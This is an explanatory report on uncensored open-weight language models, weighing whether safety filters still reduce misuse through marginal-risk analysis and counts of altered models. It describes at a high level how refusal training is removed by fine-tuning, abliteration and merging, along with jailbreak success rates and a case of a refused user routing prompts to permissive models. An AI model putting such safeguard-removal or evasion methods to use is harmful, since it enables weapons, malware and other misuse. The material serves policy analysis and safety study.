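# Uncensored open-weight language models and the value of safety filtering

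## What safety filtering is and what happens to it when weights are published

AI companies build safeguards into their chatbots so that they refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The companies train the underlying language model, the program that reads a user's text and writes the reply, to decline such requests, and they run separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Safety filtering means both measures together, as a user experiences them.

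Not every model is protected by safeguards of this kind. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and other people have altered many of these so that they no longer refuse requests. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports thousands of altered versions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Some observers conclude that the filters on commercial chatbots no longer protect anyone. Others reply that a misuser can get little from the altered models that a search engine would not provide. Judging either view requires knowing which safeguards are part of the model itself and which are separate systems around it.

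### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well, and the weights then determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for models whose weights anyone can freely download. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and users send it requests over the internet and receive answers without getting access to the weights. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models at a given date, and can be either open-weight or closed.

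Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Their developers mostly don't release the training data, according to researchers at the security firm F5 Labs quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Not everyone who uses an open-weight model runs it themselves. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) describes companies that host these models for paying customers and may add their own security controls. A host can choose to put filters in front of an open-weight model, but a customer who dislikes that choice can use the same weights elsewhere.

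### One request, followed through a closed service

Suppose a user asks a closed chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily. On a well-defended service, the request first goes through a safety filter, which is separate from the model and blocks text that looks harmful. The filter is often a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and it can stop the request before the model starts to respond.

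If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because refusal training has taught it to decline certain requests. In the common method that Bengio and colleagues describe, human evaluators rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights towards the answers they prefer. Developers also write attacks against their own models and train the models to resist them. This training leaves the model's knowledge of virology in the weights, so a cleverly worded request can sometimes draw out an answer that the model was trained to refuse.

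According to developers' own figures, cited by Bengio and colleagues, attackers who had ten tries got past the safeguards of models released between April 2024 and July 2025 about half the time, although the rate was falling. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who abused the company's Claude models. One operator in Iran made ten plainly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards did less well when the same operator broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

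If the model answers, an output filter checks the reply. It can catch a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question, which an input filter cannot. The provider also monitors accounts over time for patterns that no single message reveals, and bans the people it catches. Monitoring and bans complement safety filtering more than they form part of it, though a closed service uses them together. If a request gets past one safeguard, the next may still stop it. Bengio and colleagues call this layering of imperfect safeguards "defence-in-depth".

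In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute was to carry out the project, which aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The block led to an investigation, which traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and also had the platform send more permissive models prompts that Claude would refuse.

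This is Anthropic's account of its own safeguards, and the company does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It also does not say which models received the refused prompts, so the case is not evidence that uncensored open-weight models did the work. The case does document a user who was refused and then looked for a substitute, meaning a tool that a misuser can turn to when a filtered model refuses. Most of the dispute about uncensored models is about how good the substitutes are.

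### What a download leaves behind

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over where the model runs, which determines whether a safeguard remains after the weights are published. Filters and access rules are lost because they need the developer's own servers, while refusal training remains because it is already in the weights.

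| Safeguard | Where it works | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the request | Provider's servers | Gone, unless the new user runs one |
| Refusal training | The weights | Present until someone removes it |
| Filter on the answer | Provider's servers | Gone, unless the new user runs one |
| Account monitoring and bans | Provider's servers and records | Gone |
| Hazardous material left out of the training data | The weights, as a gap in knowledge | Still missing unless someone adds it back |

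Developers sometimes publish a filter alongside an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as valuable but notes that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. An optional filter therefore doesn't stop someone who is determined to get an answer, but it still has some use. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, these filters help protect against accidents and unsophisticated misusers, and they give companies that build products on the model ready-made safeguards.

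Supporters of open weights accept that publishing them limits a developer's control over safeguards. More than 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues against prohibiting open-weight models. The signatories acknowledge that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. In a separate paper, reported by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA write that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable" once users hold the weights. Supporters and critics disagree about how much harm follows and whether the benefits outweigh it.

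Developers also lose the ability to recall a model when they publish its weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop offering that file, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

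Banning a user also has no effect on models that run on the user's own machines. Anthropic describes a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to design a platform for monitoring the country's mobile-phone users. Anthropic closed the account, which cut off further help with the design. But it had no control over the finished platform, which ran on a local language model on the operator's own machines.

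Refusal training is the only part of safety filtering that is included when someone downloads a model, and people remove it by changing the weights. Some use malicious fine-tuning, a short period of further training that weakens the model's refusals or adds harmful capabilities. Others use abliteration, which requires no further training and alters the weights to suppress the internal signal that leads the model to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute describes removing such safeguards as quick and cheap. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals by accident. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so defences built into the weights can only make removal harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case test of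 an open-weight model has to measure what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning, as well as how it behaves when released.

### Four cases that people confuse

News that "an AI" explained something dangerous may refer to any of four quite different things.

An open-weight model is not uncensored merely because anyone can download it. Dombrowski and colleagues note that developers of the most capable open-weight models usually train them to refuse harmful requests. As released, such a model will often refuse to help someone make a weapon, though how firmly it refuses varies a good deal from one developer to another.

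An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered or trained not to refuse harmful requests. Once one person uploads such a model, others can use it without altering or training one themselves.

A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and, according to Casper and colleagues, acquires most of its core knowledge. It has never had refusal training, so there is none to remove. It has usually had little training in following instructions either, so when given a question it tends to continue the text instead of answering. A base model can therefore hold the same hazardous knowledge as an uncensored model but be a much clumsier assistant. Some developers publish the base model alongside the finished one.

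The remaining case is a closed model that someone has tricked into answering, usually with a jailbreak, which is a request worded to get around the refusals. This doesn't change the weights. If an output filter is running, it still checks the reply, and the provider can study the attempt, ban the account and repair the weakness for every user at once. Jailbreaks also work on open-weight models, but nobody can notice the attempt or repair the weakness.

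Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on the provider's own servers, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have shown safeguards to be vulnerable to this too. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the difference when they treat changes to the weights as a danger only for open-weight models. The provider of a closed model can still inspect the training data, though, and keep using its filters with the fine-tuned model.

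### The two claims

Both sides of the dispute make a comparison, and a few terms keep the comparisons straight. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from using a model, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the set of tools that a misuser is assumed to have already: a search engine and a library, say, or last year's uncensored model. Marginal risk is the difference that one more model makes to the harm one should expect:

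marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm with the baseline alone

The same model can score high or low on this measure depending on what the baseline includes, and many disagreements about open-weight models are disagreements about the baseline.

Some argue that uncensored models make filters ineffective because anyone refused by a filtered model can download another that will answer the same question. On this view, the filter hinders honest users without stopping anyone determined to do harm.

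Some argue that uncensored models give would-be attackers little that a search engine doesn't, because whatever the models can tell them is already in textbooks, scientific papers and web pages. On this view, a lack of materials and tacit knowledge holds attackers back. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to write down and mostly learned by doing.

People sometimes make these two claims together, as though each strengthened the other. The claims are compatible, but they give different reasons for thinking filters have little value. On the first claim, a filter is useless because the misuser can get the same help elsewhere, while on the second it is useless because the help was never worth much. Each claim could also be true of some models and false of others. If today's uncensored models add little to a search engine while the best closed models add a great deal, then the uncensored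 models are poor substitutes, and the filters on the closed models block help that a misuser cannot easily get by downloading an uncensored one.

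## The argument that uncensored models make filters ineffective

The claim that uncensored models have made filters useless rests on four premises:

1. Uncensored models are available to anyone.
2. They can do what a misuser would have asked the filtered model to do.
3. People whom the filtered model refuses will switch to an uncensored one.
4. Blocking answers is all that a filter does.

If all of this is true, filters do not reduce harm, because anyone who wants a dangerous answer gets it from another model and the filter protects nobody in any other way.

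The conclusion that filters do nothing follows if the premises hold in full, but not if they are only roughly right. A filter can still prevent some harm if an uncensored model does the job only half as well as the filtered one, or if some users give up after being refused.

The premise that uncensored models are available has the most visible support. Researchers at 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, which favours well-resourced groups. The uncensored models that run on a cheap laptop are generally not the ones that come closest to the best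 closed models, so evidence of availability is often not evidence of comparable capability. Some open-weight models do come close. On a test of biological troubleshooting in August 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

The premise about switching assumes a determined person with a plan, but not everyone a filter protects is like that. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions parents who accuse chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. If a chatbot declines to encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm, there is little reason to expect the teenager to download an uncensored model. The chikungunya case is a counterexample to the premise that filters only block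 answers, because the block led Anthropic to investigate and ban a whole group of accounts.

### Who argues this

Few people seem to have made the whole argument in print, though several hold positions close to it. Even two of the best-known makers of uncensored models argue for something else.

Eric Hartford has published uncensored versions of several open-weight models. In *Uncensored Models*, he calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and gives bomb-making as an example. He argues for uncensored models because he thinks that different cultures and political groups should have models that suit them, that refusals get in the way of legitimate uses such as writing a novel with evil characters, and that software on his own computer should do what he asks. He also argues that a developer who wants to add a different set of values to a model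 needs one without values already trained in. These arguments are compatible with filters on commercial services working well.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, comes a little closer to making this argument. In the NPR story that Michigan Public carried, he said that AI is an information processing and retrieval system like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. This is closer to claiming that the models add little than that filters fail. His main complaint is political. He says that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

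Critics of open weights also accept part of the argument. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* holds that Meta's safeguards have "no teeth", because Meta publishes the weights and cannot prevent anyone from misusing its models. This claim is about an open-weight model's own safeguards. Concluding that the filters on ChatGPT or Claude are useless would also require the premises about capability and switching. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a blog post for people in policy, argues that open-weight models deserve at least as much attention as access to closed models when considering AI and biological weapons. It calls for more research on safeguards and a serious debate about when to publish weights, and does not suggest that closed developers should stop filtering.

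*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats safety measures as an attribute of a whole system, meaning the model together with its interface, moderation tools and surroundings. It cites "AI safety is not a model property", an essay in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. This is a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone, but a weaker reason to dismiss the filters and account monitoring of a closed service, since these are part of the system around the model.

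The argument has had its most practical effect in companies' safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes provisions that let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. The reasoning resembles the case against filters, since a company can say that its safeguards no longer change much if an equally capable and less protected model is already on the market.

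### What "ineffective" can mean

People who call filters ineffective may mean that the blocked content is available elsewhere, that total harm is the same with or without the filter, or that the filter's benefits don't outweigh its drawbacks. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

The easiest claim to show is that the content is available elsewhere. A journalist can do this in an afternoon by finding one uncensored model that answers the blocked question competently. But total harm depends on how many people look for the content, find it, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and then act on it successfully. A filter can therefore still reduce harm when other sources exist. How much it helps depends on how many of the people it blocks try those sources and how easily they get a usable answer.

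Whether a filter is worthwhile also depends on how much it hinders honest users. Michigan Public reports complaints about chatbots that refuse innocuous requests, and quotes the head of an AI security company who sees legitimate uses for models without guardrails in cybersecurity research. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the example of researchers who need a model without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. They also object that the developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable. A participant in the discussion of an Effective Altruism Forum post, *public facing censorship is safety theater*, argues that people disagree enormously about what a chatbot should refuse, so any choice will annoy many of them.

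A filter can reduce harm and still not be worth having, if it blocks a few minor frauds but turns away a million students with ordinary chemistry homework. It can also be worth having when it rarely makes a difference, if the harm it occasionally prevents is an epidemic. The four premises, even if true, therefore support only the conclusion about total harm. A filter that prevents no harm isn't worth any drawbacks, but a critic who thinks the drawbacks are too great can argue that without appealing to uncensored models.

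### Marginal risk in six steps

Whether a filter changes total harm is a question about marginal risk, the risk added beyond a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues did the most to bring this idea into the debate over open weights. For deliberate misuse, their baseline is closed models or older technology such as web search. The group of 25 includes academics and people at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models.

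The idea has since spread well beyond defenders of open weights. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right way to judge openness. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, took the same approach in its report on open weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

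Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps:

1. Identify the threat. Name the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is likely to be, since a lone hacker and a state agency have very different resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, again without open-weight models. These may be technical, such as spam filters, or legal.
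4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: what open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, with new defences or better versions of old ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve.

They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security weaknesses automatically, because attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools to repair their systems first, and the researchers knew of no case where a malicious user had succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had made such images for years with image-editing software and simpler AI tools, but an open-weight image generator can be adapted to a particular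 person and then used by someone with no expertise, in some cases on a phone. They saw no plausible way to stop people from running models already in circulation.

The judgement about security weaknesses dates from February 2024 and needs redoing. Michigan Public reports that the most advanced closed models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, are now getting good at writing code that exploits weaknesses as well as spotting them. The method has lasted better than that judgement. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the method's steps, they found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot by itself show that open-weight models increase the risk. Companies often neglect the first step as well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that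 most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has limits. It offers no way to weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has foreseen. It also does not get companies and platforms to coordinate, even where the analysis shows that they should.

### What a filter is worth

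A little notation makes the case against filters easier to check. Let R(S) be the harm one should expect when misusers have a set of tools S. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also takes expected harm as the basic quantity for misuse, and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds. Let B be the baseline, m a frontier model that its developer can filter, and u an uncensored model. Then:

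value of the filter on m = R(B + m unfiltered) − R(B + m filtered)

harm added by releasing u = R(B + u) − R(B)

A safety filter's value is the difference between what happens with the filter and what happens without it, all else being equal. If an uncensored model is already in circulation, it is available in both cases. Releasing such a model can therefore reduce the filter's value even if the filter itself doesn't change.

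As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people try to do harm, and each success does the same amount. Ten of them would succeed with only a search engine, and 30 would succeed with an unfiltered frontier model. Before anyone releases an uncensored model, a perfect filter on the frontier model leaves all 1,000 with only the search engine, which prevents 20 successes.

If someone now releases an uncensored model, the effect depends on how good it is and how many of the refused misusers switch to it. In this example, the rest use the search engine.

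| Success rate with the uncensored model | Misusers who switch | Successes despite the filter | Successes the filter prevents | Successes the release added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such model | – | 10 | 20 | – |
| 1.5% | All | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 3% | All | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 3% | 40% | 18 | 12 | 8 |

In the last row, 400 people switch and 3% of them succeed, which makes 12 successes. The other 600 use the search engine and 1% succeed, which makes 6. The total is 18, compared with 30 without the filter.

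More generally, write p for the chance of success with a given tool and s for the share of misusers who switch. Then:

successes prevented = 1,000 × [p(m) − s × p(u) − (1 − s) × p(search)]

If the search engine is worse than the frontier model and the uncensored model is no better than the frontier model, the filter's value falls to zero only when everyone switches to the uncensored model and it is just as good as the frontier model. The mere existence of an uncensored model is therefore not enough to make the filter worthless. The filter loses value gradually as uncensored models improve and more people use them.

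The last two columns also add up to 20 whenever an uncensored model is available. This is the difference in successes between the search engine and the unfiltered frontier model, and each success that the uncensored model adds is one that the filter would otherwise have prevented. Under the example's assumptions, anyone who defends uncensored models by arguing that their release made a valuable filter useless must also accept that the release did all the harm the filter used to prevent.

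In the last row, the release raised the success rate by 80%, or 0.8 of a percentage point, and a writer can make the increase sound alarming or trivial by choosing between the two figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, and points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The size of the harm also matters, since eight more successful attacks with a pathogen would be far worse than eight more successful scams.

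The example simplifies how filters and misusers behave. If a filter stopped only half of the misusers, every figure in the column for prevented successes would halve. If some misusers gave up altogether, those figures would rise. For example, if 300 of the 600 who didn't switch did nothing at all, 15 people would succeed instead of 18. Misusers may also combine models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that they will have both a weaker open-weight model without guardrails and a stronger filtered one, so the harm from the two together could exceed the harm from either alone. The example also assumes that a filter only blocks answers. If a block also leads the provider to catch some misusers, the filter prevents some misuse even when everyone can switch to an equally good model.

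### If uncensored models add nothing to a search engine

The claim that uncensored models add nothing to a search engine can support or undermine the case against filters, depending on how much better the frontier model would be without its filter. The table uses the same invented population and assumes that all refused misusers switch.

| Does the uncensored model add to a search engine? | Would the unfiltered frontier model add to the uncensored one? | Invented success rates: search, uncensored, frontier | What follows |
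|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1%, 1%, 1% | The filter prevents 0 and is unnecessary. The release added 0. |
| No | Yes | 1%, 1%, 3% | The filter prevents 20, the most it can. The release added 0. |
| Yes | No | 1%, 3%, 3% | The filter prevents 0, because the uncensored model has defeated it. The release added 20. |
| Yes | Yes | 1%, 1.5%, 3% | The filter prevents 15. The release added 5. |

The claim that uncensored models are no better than a search engine rules out the two lower rows. If the frontier model is also no better than a search engine, its filter is unnecessary, but it would be just as unnecessary if nobody had ever released an uncensored model. If the frontier model is much better, the filter keeps all the value it had before uncensored models were released.

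Someone can consistently believe that uncensored models add nothing to what a search engine provides and that filters prevent no harm only if they also believe that the best closed models add nothing. Weidmann's comparison seems to cover AI models in general, which would make his view consistent, but also much bolder than a claim about the uncensored models people can download today.

The comparison with a search engine is usually about information, but information may not be the only source of risk. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that he worries more about altered chatbots that encourage users, and described some that respond enthusiastically to talk of building a bomb. If he is right, an uncensored model could raise the expected harm even if every fact it gives is already on the web.

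Different kinds of misuse can also belong in different rows. The *International AI Safety Report* found that chatbots from 2023 did not significantly raise biological risks above those from existing technology, while several studies showed a significant increase in sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults after the release of open-weight image generators. Image generators are not language models, but the contrast is a reason not to give a single verdict on open-weight models in general. The right row can also change over time. If a frontier model is well ahead of every uncensored one, its filter belongs in the second row. But the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Once an open-weight model has caught up and somebody has removed its refusals, the filter on the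 older closed model may prevent little misuse, though by then a filter may matter more on a newer closed model.

### Small risks that add up

Assessing models by their marginal risk has a weakness. People release new models all the time, and each one can add an amount of risk that looks acceptable while the total grows large. The *International AI Safety Report* compares this to a frog that doesn't notice the water around it slowly heating up.

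In the invented example, suppose ten uncensored models are released one after another, and each raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, from 1% at the start to 3% at the end. Each model adds only two successes among the 1,000 misusers compared with the one before it, so a reviewer might reasonably approve every one. Together they add 20 successes, and if all the misusers switch, the filter on the frontier model no longer prevents anything.

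How serious the problem looks depends on the baseline. GovAI lists several, including the performance of unaided humans, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. In the example, the tenth uncensored model adds 2 successes relative to the post-AI baseline, but the total is 20 higher than the pre-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but a company that reports only one without naming the baseline leaves readers unable to judge the risk. The same paper finds that developers are inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

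Open weights make the problem worse because nobody can withdraw them, so every release permanently raises the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful. But it calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one "a slippery slope" and warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk.

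Competitors can have the same effect on each other. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a situation in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival has done so could lead to this situation. Suppose two companies have models that would be equally useful to misusers without filters. The first company to drop its filter adds 20 successes in the example. The second adds none, since everyone who wants unfiltered help already has it. Each company can then truthfully say that its own filter would make no difference, although restoring both filters could bring the number back down.

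The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* objects that marginal risk has become an accepted concept that justifies unacceptable risk-taking. The discussion under it was partly about this arithmetic. One participant thought that with three to ten leading developers, each one's share should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagreed, giving the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% risk of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2%. Without one of the developers it is still 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The more the risks overlap, the smaller each marginal risk looks, even when the total is large.

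The usual reply is to keep using marginal risk but add a fixed limit on total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk and judge each marginal increase against it. If the limit in the example were 16 successes, the first three uncensored models would pass and the fourth would not, even though it adds no more than the others. The report also notes that better defences elsewhere in society could keep marginal risk low as models improve, and total risk would then reach the limit more slowly.

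This answers the objection in principle, but in practice the limit has to exist, and Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. A limit also works only if people apply it before a model is released. They conclude that any response after release has to come from the wider ecosystem.

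## How uncensored models are made, copied and used

The claim that filters no longer protect anyone depends on the premise that anyone can get an uncensored model, and the evidence for that premise is strong. People can remove a model's refusals cheaply, thousands of altered models are in circulation, and someone without a suitable computer can now rent access to one. Who uses these models, and what for, is much harder to establish.

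### Why refusals come off

Refusal training comes late in a model's development, so someone who wants a model without refusals can undo that smaller change without repeating the expensive early training. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) describes safeguards of this kind as a thin layer above a capable model and thinks people will probably always be able to remove them. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which tests how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

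Fine-tuning is one way to remove the safety layer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found people using two kinds of training material. Some collections contain harmful content, which the model learns to produce. Others consist of ordinary conversations from which somebody has deleted the refusals and moral cautions, so the model sees only examples of answering. The training is cheap because it usually adjusts only a small part of the weights. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200.

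As a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers found that these numbers show a recognisable pattern, which they call the refusal direction, when the model is about to refuse. Abliteration prevents the model from forming this pattern, so it answers the request.

This can damage the model. Hadley notes that altered models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave differently in other ways. The damage was small in Sokhansanj's tests, where about 3% of the altered models' replies were errors or nonsense, compared with none of the unaltered models' replies.

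People also merge models by combining the weights of two or more into one. They might merge a model that doesn't refuse requests with another that reasons well. The merged model's rate of answering harmful questions often falls between those of the original models. In one case that Lin and colleagues tested, the original models answered 85% and 47% of a set of harmful questions, and the merged model answered 58%.

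### How little skill it takes

Removing a language model's refusals used to take someone who understood its inner workings, but Weidmann's program now automates abliteration. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a May 2026 Financial Times report syndicated in The Irish Times, describes how the Financial Times used the program on Meta's Llama 3.3 in tests with Alice, an AI security company. The process took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, and the altered model answered questions that the original had refused. In the same tests, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details and answered a question about a chemical attack.

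Alice had already published its own test of the program, *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), in which it put 110 dangerous requests to each of six models before and after altering them. The requests covered biological and chemical weapons, child exploitation, malware, phishing and violent extremism. The original models consistently refused, while the altered versions answered between 96% and 100% of the requests. One model went from refusing everything to answering everything, and Orr concludes that strong refusal training does not make a model more resistant to abliteration.

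Alice sells protection against this kind of danger, and other researchers have found lower rates. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful questions to 84 uncensored models, which answered 69% on average, and to 22 ordinary ones, which answered 23%. Sokhansanj found that 20 altered models complied with 80% of 50 requests, against 19% for five unaltered models. Alice altered its six models itself, whereas the other researchers tested models that many people had uploaded, made by various methods and with varying success. A model labelled "uncensored" may therefore still refuse quite often. These tests measured whether a model answers, which is easier to establish than whether the answer would help anyone.

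Refusals may be harder to remove from some models than Orr suggests. Sokhansanj found that the share of altered models based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, and suggests that Phi's refusals may be harder to remove. But people may simply have lost interest in Phi.

Hadley says that safeguards get harder to remove as models grow, although researchers have removed them from Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. Nobody has publicly shown whether removal works on the newest models of that size or larger.

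### How fast the supply has grown

The most detailed count of uncensored models is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by 10a Labs. The researchers searched Hugging Face for telltale words in several languages and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidates and used GPT-5 to categorize them. About 30% were irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges.

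A compressed copy stores each weight less precisely, which makes the file smaller and lets the model run on a cheaper computer, usually with some loss of quality. The researchers did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand or measure how often it was wrong, so the totals are estimates.

From January 2024 to October 2025, people published about 89 originals a month. Weidmann's program came into use in November 2025, and over the next four and a half months the average was about 338 a month. The number of accounts that had published at least one original rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

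The program accounts for much of this growth but probably not all of it. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after the program's release, people using other methods published about 155 originals a month, well above the earlier average. The supply was also growing before the program existed. Lin and colleagues, who include compressed copies, counted 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025.

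The altered models are based on models from several countries. 10a Labs traced 57% of them to Western developers, chiefly Meta, Google and Mistral, and 38% to Chinese developers, chiefly Alibaba. Chinese models made up only 1% of new entries in early 2024 but have made up around half since the spring of 2025. The researchers attribute this to the wide availability of Alibaba's models. If developers in one country stopped publishing weights, people could still use models from elsewhere.

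### Why deleting a repository does not remove a model

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a page that holds its files. The site can delete a repository, but other accounts have often copied the model by then.

Different people mostly make and copy the models. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published compressed copies. Most makers publish one model and stop, while three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies. The largest takes requests from users and runs a partly automated process. Another converts models of every kind, and uncensored ones make up only 6% of its output.

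Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but they are unevenly spread. One maker's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Everyone else's originals average about two, and some may have none. Deleting the only repository of an obscure model could make it very hard to find, but deleting one repository of a popular model does little to limit access to it.

One of the three big copying accounts, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The researchers say copies of these models are still available elsewhere.

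Copies also spread to other websites. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the uncensored models they had found on Hugging Face, and found 3,826 of them, about a third, on at least one. Many people get their models from Ollama, a program that downloads models from its own online library and runs them on the user's computer. No platform can delete files that people have already saved.

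If every copy of an uncensored model were deleted, someone could still remake it, because the original open-weight model and the means of altering it would remain available. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his program accessible in case platforms such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

Copying is concentrated in a few large accounts, which gives platforms some influence. 10a Labs points out that acting against a few of these accounts would affect more of the supply than acting against the same number of makers. This could slow the spread of new models and make them less convenient to run, but it would not recall models already released.

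### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of the number of uncensored models range from a few thousand to more than 12,000, mostly because researchers count different things.

| Source | Period covered | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Up to July 2025 | Models without adequate safeguards, including compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Repositories with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" in their descriptions | 8,608 |
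| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals only | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and harmful training data | 12,360 |
| NPR | 2026 | Abliterated models listed on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |

Lin and colleagues could not run every model, so they mapped which models were derived from which and what data they were trained on. They then used a program to infer from this map which models lacked safeguards. The program could identify a model whose description did not mention refusals if its parent and training data were both uncensored. Of the 11,598 models it found, 8,647 were compressed copies. Excluding these leaves about 2,950, close to 10a Labs's count of originals.

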